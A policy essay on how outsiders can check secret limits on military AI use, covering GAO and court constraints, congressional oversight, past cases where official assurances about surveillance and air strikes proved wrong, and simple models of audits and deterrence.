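Committees have few technical staff, so they often ask the GAO to do the detailed work. Federal law gives the GAO the right to see government agencies' records, and its cleared auditors regularly examine classified weapons programmes. If an agency refuses, the GAO can formally demand the records and then sue, though it seldom sues. In 2002 it sued Vice President Cheney for records of his energy task force. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the GAO had no standing, and the GAO did not appeal.

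The GAO has narrower access to intelligence work. It cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence tells agencies to cooperate with the GAO in general, but largely bars reviews of collection operations, analytical techniques, counterintelligence and intelligence funding.

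This matters for AI because several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, are part of the Pentagon. An auditor who asks how the Army uses a model to forecast repairs will probably get an answer. But if the auditor asks how an intelligence agency uses the same model to search messages, the agency can refer the question to the intelligence committees because it concerns an analytical technique. The GAO can also examine many contractors' records, but a supplier that cannot see military prompts has no records of them to hand over.

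The GAO is the best source of public evidence among the bodies described here because it publishes much of its work, such as its survey of ten Pentagon AI projects. But it cannot order anyone to act on its findings, and Congress can end its assignments. The Senate bill, for example, would repeal a requirement for the GAO to review missile defence programmes.

### Why secret uses seldom reach a judge

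Federal judges can read classified evidence, but someone with standing must first bring a case. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending". The list of targets was secret, so they had little way to prove this.

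Even a plaintiff with standing may be denied evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash sued the government. Without reading the accident report, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

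Secrecy can also prevent suppliers from resolving a contract dispute in court. In a 2011 case over a cancelled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented the contractors from proving their defence, and the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. If an AI company sued the Pentagon for breaking a usage limit on a classified network, a court might do the same, and the company would get neither a ruling nor compensation.

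Judges are also reluctant to second-guess military decisions. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the United States had been wrong to destroy a Sudanese medicine factory with cruise missiles in 1998. In 2017 the same court dismissed a case over a drone strike in Yemen. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but in a separate opinion she asked who would check such power if the courts did not, and called congressional oversight "a joke".

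Courts have good reasons for restraint. A judge cannot know what a commander knew about a moving target, and a trial could expose an informant. But the three obstacles reinforce one another in surveillance cases, where the person affected usually does not know about the surveillance.

Anthropic got past these obstacles because the Pentagon had publicly harmed it by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The evidence emerged partly by accident. Officials claimed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, so the company had to explain under oath what it could and could not access, which revealed how little it can see of Claude's use on classified networks. Similarly, a lawsuit about a power supply revealed that Grok was in use within Project Maven.

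Sworn evidence of this kind is more reliable than a press statement, because the other side can contest it and a witness who lies risks prosecution. But each side files what helps its case. Neither side in the Anthropic cases needed the military's prompts to win, so nobody produced them.

### Does Congress oversee military AI?

Politicians of both parties present congressional oversight as a working check. The Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027* lists oversight among the purposes of the House bill. It is easier to judge the claim by looking separately at what each body can see, whom it can tell and what it can make happen.

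| Body | What can it see? | Whom can it tell? | What can it make happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence committees | Required reports, briefings and whatever a subpoena or budget threat obtains | The public, if the material is unclassified | New laws and conditions on money |
| Intelligence committees | Briefings on secret surveillance, sometimes for a few members only | Mostly other cleared members | New laws, conditions on money and, rarely, declassification |
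| GAO | Most Pentagon records, but little about core intelligence work | Congress, and usually the public | Recommendations |
| Courts | Evidence in cases that survive standing and secrecy claims | The public, apart from sealed material | Binding orders |

Congress does best on the last question, because it can ban a use of AI, stop paying for a system or write a limit into law, none of which a supplier or an inspector general can do. It is weak at finding out that something is wrong. If officers in one unit began approving every target that Maven proposed after a two-second look, no existing report would mention it, no member would know to subpoena the logs, and the families of people killed in the strikes would probably lose in court. Congress might never learn of the practice, though it could end it within weeks if it did.

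Defenders of the present system argue that elected committees are still the proper external check. Committee members answer to voters, unlike judges or technology executives, so Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" does not apply to them. They can weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of losing a war. They can also examine secrets without publishing them, which addresses the military's strongest reason for refusing outsiders.

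The record gives this argument some support. The Senate committee's Republicans accepted AI rules that Democrats had drafted, even though the rules went against the general direction of the administration's policy. The inspector general's inquiry into Hegseth's Signal messages began after the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Reed, asked for it together.

In both cases, though, the members already knew what to look for. A magazine editor had published the Signal story after an official added him to the chat by mistake, and the dispute with Anthropic had been in the news for months before the committee wrote its rules. The boat strikes were public too, so Congress knew there was a video to demand. Congress gets no such notice when AI is misused on a classified network, unless an operator reports it or the law requires someone to send the committees the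 logs.

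## What was found when secret or self-reported limits were later examined?

Governments and suppliers have previously given assurances similar to those about military AI, and outsiders later saw the evidence behind some of them. Most of the assurances examined here were wrong in some important way, although several of the people who gave them seem to have believed what they said.

These seven cases cannot show how often militaries break their limits, because most became known through somebody exposing a failure. Agencies that keep to their rules don't make the news. The cases are better evidence of how errors stay hidden and who eventually finds them.

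| Case | Assurance | Who checked, and how | Finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | Searches used only numbers that met a legal standard | A secret court, after the government reported its own breach | Daily searches with thousands of other numbers | Nearly 3 years to reach the court, over 7 to reach the public |
| Section 702 surveillance | The programme was lawful and closely supervised | An oversight board with access to classified information | No intentional abuse, but some systemic errors | 6 years from the programme's start |
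| Air strikes in Iraq | About one strike in 157 killed civilians | Two journalists who visited the sites | About one in five did | 18 months of reporting |
| Kabul drone strike | The missile stopped a car bomb | Reporters, using video and interviews | It killed 10 civilians | 19 days |
| Microsoft and Israel's military | No evidence of misuse | Reporters with inside sources, then Microsoft | Evidence supporting parts of the reports | 133 days |
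| Lavender | The army does not use AI to identify militants | A reporter who interviewed six officers | Their account contradicts the army's | Unresolved since April 2024 |
| Minab school strike | People make the final decisions | The military's own inquiry | Unpublished, but leaks mention over-reliance on AI | Still unpublished after almost nine months |

### The phone-records programme

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret, allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to start collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, but not what they said. Nearly all the records belonged to people under no suspicion, so the court set a limit. The NSA could search the records for a phone number only if specific facts gave it a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" about that number.

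The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that its computers compared with the incoming records every day. In August 2006 it told the court that the foreign numbers on this list had all met the standard, and it repeated this in later reports. In January 2009 the government admitted that this was wrong. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, about 11 percent, had met the standard.

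The NSA said some staff had thought the limit applied only to records already in the archive, not to those still arriving. The judge wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the mistake. The NSA also conceded that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

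The NSA's technical fixes did not work reliably either. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard, without realising that they were using the restricted data. The agency retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts searched with another 280 unchecked numbers the following winter.

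The judge wrote that the court needed every confidence that officials were doing their utmost to comply, but that it "no longer has such confidence". From March 2009, the NSA needed the court's permission for each intelligence search, except when someone's life was in imminent danger. The court let the collection continue.

This court could read secret evidence and stop the searches, powers that most outside checkers of military AI lack. But it learned how the system worked from the agency it was supervising, so it kept renewing its approval for more than two years based on a false description. The case also supports internal checks, because the government found the breach and reported it without waiting for a leak.

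The public learned nothing from that report. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. In June the Guardian revealed the programme, using documents leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The 2009 order became public on 10 September 2013 through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, as the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013) records.

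The disclosures also led to the first full outside study of the programme, which had collected millions of people's records. Thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, to investigate, and its members received classified briefings and saw the system demonstrated at the NSA. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) followed within eight months. The board saw no evidence of bad faith in the compliance failures, but it concluded that the programme had no valid legal basis, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

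### A surveillance programme that came out better

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's second study was more favourable. It examined Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government obtain the emails and calls of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their communications with Americans. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) found "no evidence of intentional abuse" and judged the programme valuable. The agencies' compliance staff and overseers from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office had been finding breaches, which the government reported to the court.

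Most of the breaches were minor. In the latest figures declassified at the time, more than half were late notices to the overseers, and many others came from mistyped addresses. Others were more serious. For over a year, checks meant to show that a target had entered the United States were incomplete or, for some targets, missing. Twice, analysts targeted one person to learn about another whom the law protected, because they had misunderstood the rule against doing so.

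The government calculated a breach rate of well under one percent by dividing the number of known incidents by the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under surveillance. The rate therefore leaves out breaches that nobody noticed. It is also a poor guide to how often officials misuse collected messages, because the number of searches can't be reliably estimated from the number of identifiers.

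The FBI's searches later became the main problem. A court opinion released in 2023 reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including some for people arrested at protests. Congress tightened the rules in 2024 and told the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's practices. The inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) concluded that the widespread improper searching appeared to have ended. But according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the review based this conclusion on reports from the FBI and the Justice Department's own overseers.

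Those reports may have been incomplete. The Brennan Center reports that in August 2024 the overseers learned of a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search the data without anyone counting the searches. The official totals for searches about Americans were 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, but Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the true totals are unknown because the FBI did not track every search. The improvement may still be real, but the missing counts make it harder to measure. Once again, people inside the government discovered the gap.

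### Air strikes in Iraq

The American-led coalition that fought the Islamic State group in Iraq called its air campaign one of the most precise in history. By late 2017 it acknowledged that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes there, or about one in 157, had killed civilians. It usually used its own records and aerial video to assess reports of deaths, and seldom visited a site or interviewed witnesses.

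For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State had lost the territory. To avoid choosing only the worst cases, they picked three areas and tried to examine every strike there, 103 in all. They interviewed survivors and local officials, studied bomb fragments and satellite images, and gave the coordinates to coalition analysts at an air base in Qatar. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate.

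This is stronger evidence than a list of known tragedies, because the sample also included strikes that had harmed no civilians. With about 100 strikes, chance could shift the result by roughly eight percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. But the three areas may not represent all of Iraq. Strikes in open desert probably killed fewer civilians than strikes on towns, so it would be wrong to apply the rate to all 14,000.

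Some of the dead were near a real military target, but many died because of wrong or outdated intelligence. One survivor, Basim Razzo, lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew when the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul in 2015. The coalition posted a video of the strike online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The pilots had hit the intended buildings, so the strike looked like a success from the air. Military AI could produce the same kind of error if its records show only that a weapon hit its intended target.

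### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white car in Kabul. The military said that it had stopped an imminent attack on the airport, and that large secondary explosions suggested the car had held a bomb. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike".

The New York Times published a different account on 10 September. Its reporters had visited the site, interviewed relatives and colleagues of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and obtained security-camera footage of his last day. He worked for an American aid group, and the suspicious containers he had loaded into the car apparently held water. The reporters found no sign of a second large explosion. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed 10 civilians, seven of them children.

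An Air Force inspector general then reviewed the strike, found no violation of law, and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Documents that the Times obtained through a lawsuit and published in January 2023 showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. The military had evidence against its public account before most of the public heard it.

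The correction took only 19 days because Kabul was full of cameras and reporters could reach the house, so it was possible to show that the dead were civilians without classified files. Learning what the analysts had known took 16 months and a court case.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Suppliers' assurances have had similar problems. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used the company's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza, or had broken its terms of service. Microsoft had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

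On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days later the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

In September Microsoft's president told employees that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including evidence about the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He did not say that Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance, and the review was still open.

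Microsoft did not read any of the military's data because its privacy commitments forbade it, so the reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Some of this material probably existed in May, so the first review may have missed evidence the company already had. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access, and that the reporting had helped. With a precise allegation about one unit and one kind of data, the reviewers had something to look for in the accounts.

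A supplier of AI to a classified network would find this harder. Microsoft could see how much storage its customer was using, whereas Anthropic cannot see even the risk scores on military prompts. Microsoft's remedy was also limited, because the data it had been storing was apparently already gone by the time it acted. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to questions, according to GeekWire.

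### Lavender and the Israeli army's denial

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did this even though a sample check had found that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

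The army denied using AI to identify or predict who is a militant. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence sources, and said that its analysts had to verify each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database can also rank people, and tired officers can reduce a required careful check to 20 seconds.

A lecture recorded in 2023, before the war, weakens the denial. In it, a colonel in charge of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described software that starts from known members of an armed group and finds others. The Guardian reported on the recording a week after Abraham's article. The recording supports the claim that the army had such technology, but it cannot show how officers used it in Gaza.

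The six officers who described Lavender were anonymous, and outsiders do not know how many of the people on its list the army attacked, how the army measured the 10 percent error rate, or how common the 20-second checks were. Nobody outside the Israeli state is known to have examined the system. If the software recorded the times at which an officer opened and approved each file, an examiner could test the claim about review times in an afternoon.

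### Minab and the unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has disclosed much less about AI's role in the Minab school strike than anonymous officials have. It acknowledges using AI tools in the Iran campaign and says that people make the final decisions. It has not published the findings of its inquiry. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and "I don't think it was us." By July, the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

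The inquiry itself moved fairly quickly. On 5 March, within a week of the strike, Reuters reported that investigators thought US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, received the findings in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study.

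On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. On 13 July, a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told colleagues the report would stay private until after the 3 November elections, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The report had still not been released by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

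Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the conflict-monitoring group Airwars used public sources to identify 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, a little below the early reports of more than 170. The work took months because Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, obstacles that reporters in Kabul had not faced.

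Leaked accounts of the cause differ. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By October, Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry had found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that the model does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

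These accounts may all be true. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information never reached the people who prepared targets. Software using the old entry could then have recommended the site, and an officer looking at the recommendation would have seen nothing wrong.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources, who described a different failure: the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and people ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software had flagged the problem, and the remedy would be to block strikes on targets with outdated files until someone re-checks them. If officers instead approved the site because they trusted Maven's recommendation,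 they would need more time and independent information. Outsiders don't have the inquiry's report or the system's logs, which could show which of these happened.

Claims in AI's favour also lack evidence. Supporters of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm to civilians, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for this. A rise in deaths would not prove that AI caused it, since the military might have struck more targets or fought in more crowded places. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

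## When is it reasonable to trust a limit that outsiders cannot check?

Voters and legislators cannot tell from those seven cases how much to trust the next assurance. But they can begin to judge it without secret records by asking what the same officials would have said after a breach and what consequences they would have faced for a false statement.

### The case for trusting the chain of command

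The official argument for trust, made in the June presidential memorandum, is that Americans trust their military because of "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with elections and ends with the people who carry out a mission. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the same chain. People at each level can punish those at the next. Voters can vote out a president's party, a president can dismiss a defense secretary, and a secretary can relieve a commander. But voters cannot remove an outside examiner whose mistake keeps a weapon from troops who need it.

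Keeping a limit secret can also save lives. Suppose targeting software refuses to recommend strikes within 200 metres of a hospital. An enemy who learns the distance can park rocket launchers 150 metres away, which endangers the patients as well as the troops under fire. A military can therefore have an innocent reason for hiding the details of a limit, although Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, and that this does not make the raid unjust.

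Officers also have more to lose than most people who vouch for their own conduct. Under American military law, an officer who knowingly signs a false official statement can go to prison for up to five years, and a war crime can bring a life sentence. A large programme also involves many people, any of whom might expose a lie about it to a reporter or an inspector general. If the lie comes out, the military loses credibility with Congress and with allies who share intelligence.

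A military has its own reasons to respect many limits on its AI, because software that picks the wrong targets wastes missiles and can kill friendly troops. Companies have no mandate to police the state, although courts, legislators and auditors do.

### Two former officials assess the argument

Days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published two assessments by former officials in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy.

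Nguyen, the more favourable of the two, argues that the government needs its own means of deciding when to trust AI, because it depends on AI that it did not design and cannot replicate. The Biden administration sent advanced models to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. The new policy brings testing in-house and places accountability "where authority already lives", with commanders and agency heads.

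He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and lists independent evaluation among the means the government is building. The memorandum itself tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write the test methods for their own systems, and it does not use the word "independent".

Horowitz sees more continuity than change. He agrees with experts from both parties who have argued for years that people should be kept responsible for what AI does. However, he doubts the administration, which he thinks has acted for 18 months as if executive power had no constraints. He served under Biden, so Trump's supporters may discount that judgment, but his main point would hold for any president. He writes that a system of human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances". The chain of command therefore depends on courts and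 legislators outside it.

Both men end by calling on Congress to act. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the dispute with Anthropic never settled who decides what is lawful. Horowitz wants Congress to keep watching how the national security agencies use AI.

### How much a clean report is worth

If an official can make a statement just as easily whether or not it is true, the statement is weak evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the size of the update depends on how much more often the evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false.

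Suppose a military has 100 secret limits, of which it keeps 80 and breaks 20. An outsider who knows only this should be 80 percent confident that any one of them is kept. The military then issues a clean report, meaning one that mentions no breach, on all 80 limits it has kept and on 18 of the 20 it has broken. Of these 98 clean reports, 80 are true, so a clean report raises the outsider's confidence from 80 percent to about 82 percent.

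Suppose an auditor examines the same 100 limits, catches 70 percent of the broken ones and never raises a false alarm. All 80 intact limits pass, along with 6 of the 20 broken ones, so a clean audit raises confidence that a limit is intact to 80/86, or about 93 percent.

| Evidence | Kept limits that look clean | Broken limits that look clean | Confidence that a limit is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80% |
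| Clean self-report | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 82% |
| Clean audit | 80 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 93% |

The figures are invented, but the audit would be stronger evidence than the self-report whatever the starting point. Someone who began at 50 percent confidence would move to 53 percent after the self-report and 77 percent after the audit. An audit that caught only 10 percent of breaches would be no stronger evidence than the self-report.

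A military could issue a clean report after 90 percent of its breaches without many people lying. This would happen if it noticed half of its breaches and admitted one in five of those. In the phone-records case, some NSA staff seem to have believed what the agency told the court, but the reports were still inaccurate.

If the same office writes ten clean reports with the same blind spot, the tenth adds almost no confidence. Ten clean reports would raise confidence from 80 to 92 percent if each were an independent test.

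The criminal law argument has some force. If officials had to swear to a specific statement, and fear of prosecution led them to sign for only half of the broken limits, a signed statement would raise confidence that a limit had been kept to 89 percent. This works only if the statement is precise enough to be proved false. It would be much easier to prosecute an official for falsely swearing that "an officer reviewed each of these 400 targets for at least two minutes" than for falsely swearing that "humans will always make final decisions".

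### When the judge is a party

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Sagar explains why democracies find it hard to prevent this abuse. If a state needs secrets, somebody has to judge which disclosures would cause harm. That job falls to the executive branch, whose conduct the disclosures might expose. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

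Secrecy weakens voters' control over officials, because voters cannot punish what they never hear about. Officials can also defend a policy with evidence that nobody else may see. In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful against terrorism, but that he could give no public examples because the programme was classified. Voters could not check the claim, but it would not have been sensible to dismiss it either, since some secret evidence is real.

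Even scrupulous people who judge their own conduct get too little correction. Strangers find the mistakes in public work, but a person whom a classified model wrongly lists as a militant never learns of the listing, and the engineer who could recognise the fault may lack the clearance to see it. Sagar paraphrases Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

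Secrecy can also hide changes to the limit. Suppose an unpublished rule requires two officers to approve each AI-generated target in January but only one by December. The military can truthfully report all year that it follows its policy, while the public keeps trusting the limit without knowing that the military has loosened it.

Sagar applies the same argument to overseers. If a congressional committee or an independent regulator examines the secrets in private, citizens cannot see whether it did the job properly. Committee members may cover up a breach if they belong to the president's party, or exploit it if they belong to the other. Sagar concludes that secret oversight still leaves citizens without the information they need for rational trust.

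This is a serious objection to any external check on classified AI, but it goes too far, because citizens who cannot see what an overseer sees can still find out who appoints it and whether it has published unwelcome findings before. Aftergood's (2014) review of Sagar's later book, *Secrets and Leaks*, reports that between 1996 and 2012 an appeals panel inside the executive branch completely overturned agencies' secrecy decisions in 27 percent of the cases it reviewed, and partly overturned them in another 41 percent. People probably appeal against the most doubtful decisions, so these rates cannot be applied to all secrets. But the panel's record shows that officials will overrule others in their own branch of government when their job is to review those officials' decisions.

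### Why leaks are an unreliable substitute

Sagar argues that, in practice, democracies learn about abuses of secrecy mainly from leaks. This supports the claim that lies eventually come out, but leaks are a poor basis for trust because readers cannot verify an anonymous source and the person who decides what to reveal is unelected.

In the later book, Sagar accepts that an official may be morally justified in breaking the law to expose an abuse of authority. The evidence must be clear, the danger to the public must not be disproportionate, and the official must act openly and reveal no more than necessary. He would allow anonymous disclosure only of gross wrongdoing. Aftergood thinks Edward Snowden appears to have met most or all of these conditions, but finds it unsettling that he fled prosecution. Manosevitz, reviewing *Secrets and Leaks* for the CIA's journal, accepts that secrecy leaves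 intelligence programmes open to abuse, and considers both the abuse and the leaks damaging to security.

AI may make leaks rarer. A leak requires a person who knows what happened and objects to it. If a model reads the messages that 40 analysts used to read, and one analyst supervises the model, there are 39 fewer people who might object.

### When breaking a limit pays

Checks can change what a military does, as well as what outsiders should believe. The inspection game is a simple model of this effect. One player chooses whether to keep a limit, and an inspector chooses whether to check. The first player has no incentive to break the limit if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from a breach.

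Suppose a unit could save time by skipping the second review of AI-generated targets. If skipping the review gains the unit 10 points and getting caught loses it 40, the unit will do the review when the chance of detection is at least 25 percent. An examiner who notices 70 percent of the breaches in the files they open must therefore open at least 36 percent of all files.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does skipping the review pay? |
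|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report only | 10% | 4 points | Yes |
| Examiner opens 1 file in 5 | 14% | 5.6 points | Yes |
| Examiner opens 2 files in 5 | 28% | 11.2 points | No |

The examiner's incentives matter too. If every unit does its reviews, opening files looks like a waste of money. An examiner who wants to save money stops opening them, and units again gain by skipping reviews. Suppose the examiner loses 1 point for each file opened and gains 10 for each breach caught. At a 70 percent catch rate, the examiner breaks even when about one file in seven contains a breach. Breaches settle at that rate in the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

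Doubling the penalty would not lower the breach rate. The examiner would open half as many files, since that would be enough to deter the unit, and would still break even at one breach in seven. Lowering the rate requires making examinations cheaper or taking the choice away from the examiner, for example with a law requiring it to open 40 percent of the files regardless of past findings.

The model fits soldiers badly in some respects. A soldier who thinks an incoming drone is about to kill the whole crew will not weigh a penalty that might follow in two years. The model also leaves out that most soldiers follow rules because of training and conviction. The person who gains from a breach may not be the one who is blamed for it. A commander who wants more strikes per day gets the credit for speed, while a junior analyst may get the blame for a missed check. Nobody decides to commit an accidental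 breach, so a penalty can only encourage people to take more care.

States fit it even less well. Taxpayers would pay any fine on the Pentagon, and the president, who commands the armed forces, can pardon their members. In November 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one convicted of murder and the other awaiting trial for it. Almost no penalty would deter a government that believes a breach could win a war.

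A heavier penalty also gives people a stronger reason to hide evidence. If doubling the penalty leads a unit to conceal breaches so well that the chance of detection halves, the expected penalty stays the same. In a classified system, the people being investigated often control the records, so how easily they can alter or delete those records may matter more than the severity of the punishment.

### Can citizens authorise what they cannot see?

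A democracy might be entitled to keep a limit secret if its citizens have agreed to the secrecy. In *Democratic Secrecy* (2004), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a conflict within democracy itself. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they would support cannot work if they are made public. Secrecy is extensive in the United States, where Thompson cites an official count of more than 3.5 million new secrets a year.

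To solve this problem, he and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens can then debate the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. Under this test, the Pentagon could keep AI-generated targets secret while publishing a rule that an officer must review each one, but it could not secretly exempt one command from the rule.

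Sagar objects that even explaining why something is secret can reveal too much, and that officials decide when it does. His example was the American intelligence budget. The government had refused for decades to publish the total, saying that doing so would expose sources and methods. That example now weakens his objection because, as Aftergood notes, Congress later overturned long-standing barriers to disclosing the budget. Officials may describe a secret as unavoidable when nobody has yet forced them to disclose it.

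The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska makes a stronger case for secrecy in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). She argues that people can have a duty to obey a democratic law they think mistaken, because its authority comes from how it was made, not its content. Citizens can therefore authorise the rules under which officials act without knowing each decision. A secret order to an intelligence officer is meant to guide the officer, so the public does not need to read it. But she excludes deep secrets, whose existence is itself secret, because a state cannot expect people to respect a restriction they have never heard of.

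Mokrosinska's more recent essay, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), deals with governments that break their own rules and plead necessity. One common defence is that accountability may give way once a threat passes some threshold. Mokrosinska replies that each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until nothing remains of the principle. Necessity can at most vindicate such secrecy afterwards, if the community looks back and has no reason to regret it. The community can hardly judge this unless it eventually learns what happened.

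By these standards the memorandum's classified annex is not a deep secret, because the White House announced that there would be one. But outsiders cannot tell whether the annex passes Gutmann and Thompson's test. It passes if it contains only operational details and fails if it loosens a limit that the public text appears to set.

Citizens may have good reason to let their government keep the rules for a weapon secret, and the government may have every right to do so, but that is not evidence that anyone follows the rules.

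### Trust, trustworthiness and audits that only reassure

The White House calls the military "among the most trusted institutions in American life". In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher O'Neill explains why this kind of general trust is the wrong kind of evidence. Polls measure attitudes to whole professions. In a British poll from 2007, 90 percent of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists, but a patient could not learn from this whether a particular doctor was any good. In practice, people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, which is hard because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

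O'Neill suggests judging particular claims by evidence of the speaker's honesty, reliability, competence and motives. Someone could then reasonably believe the Navy when it reports that a missile hit its test target, but doubt an intelligence agency when it reports no improper searches.

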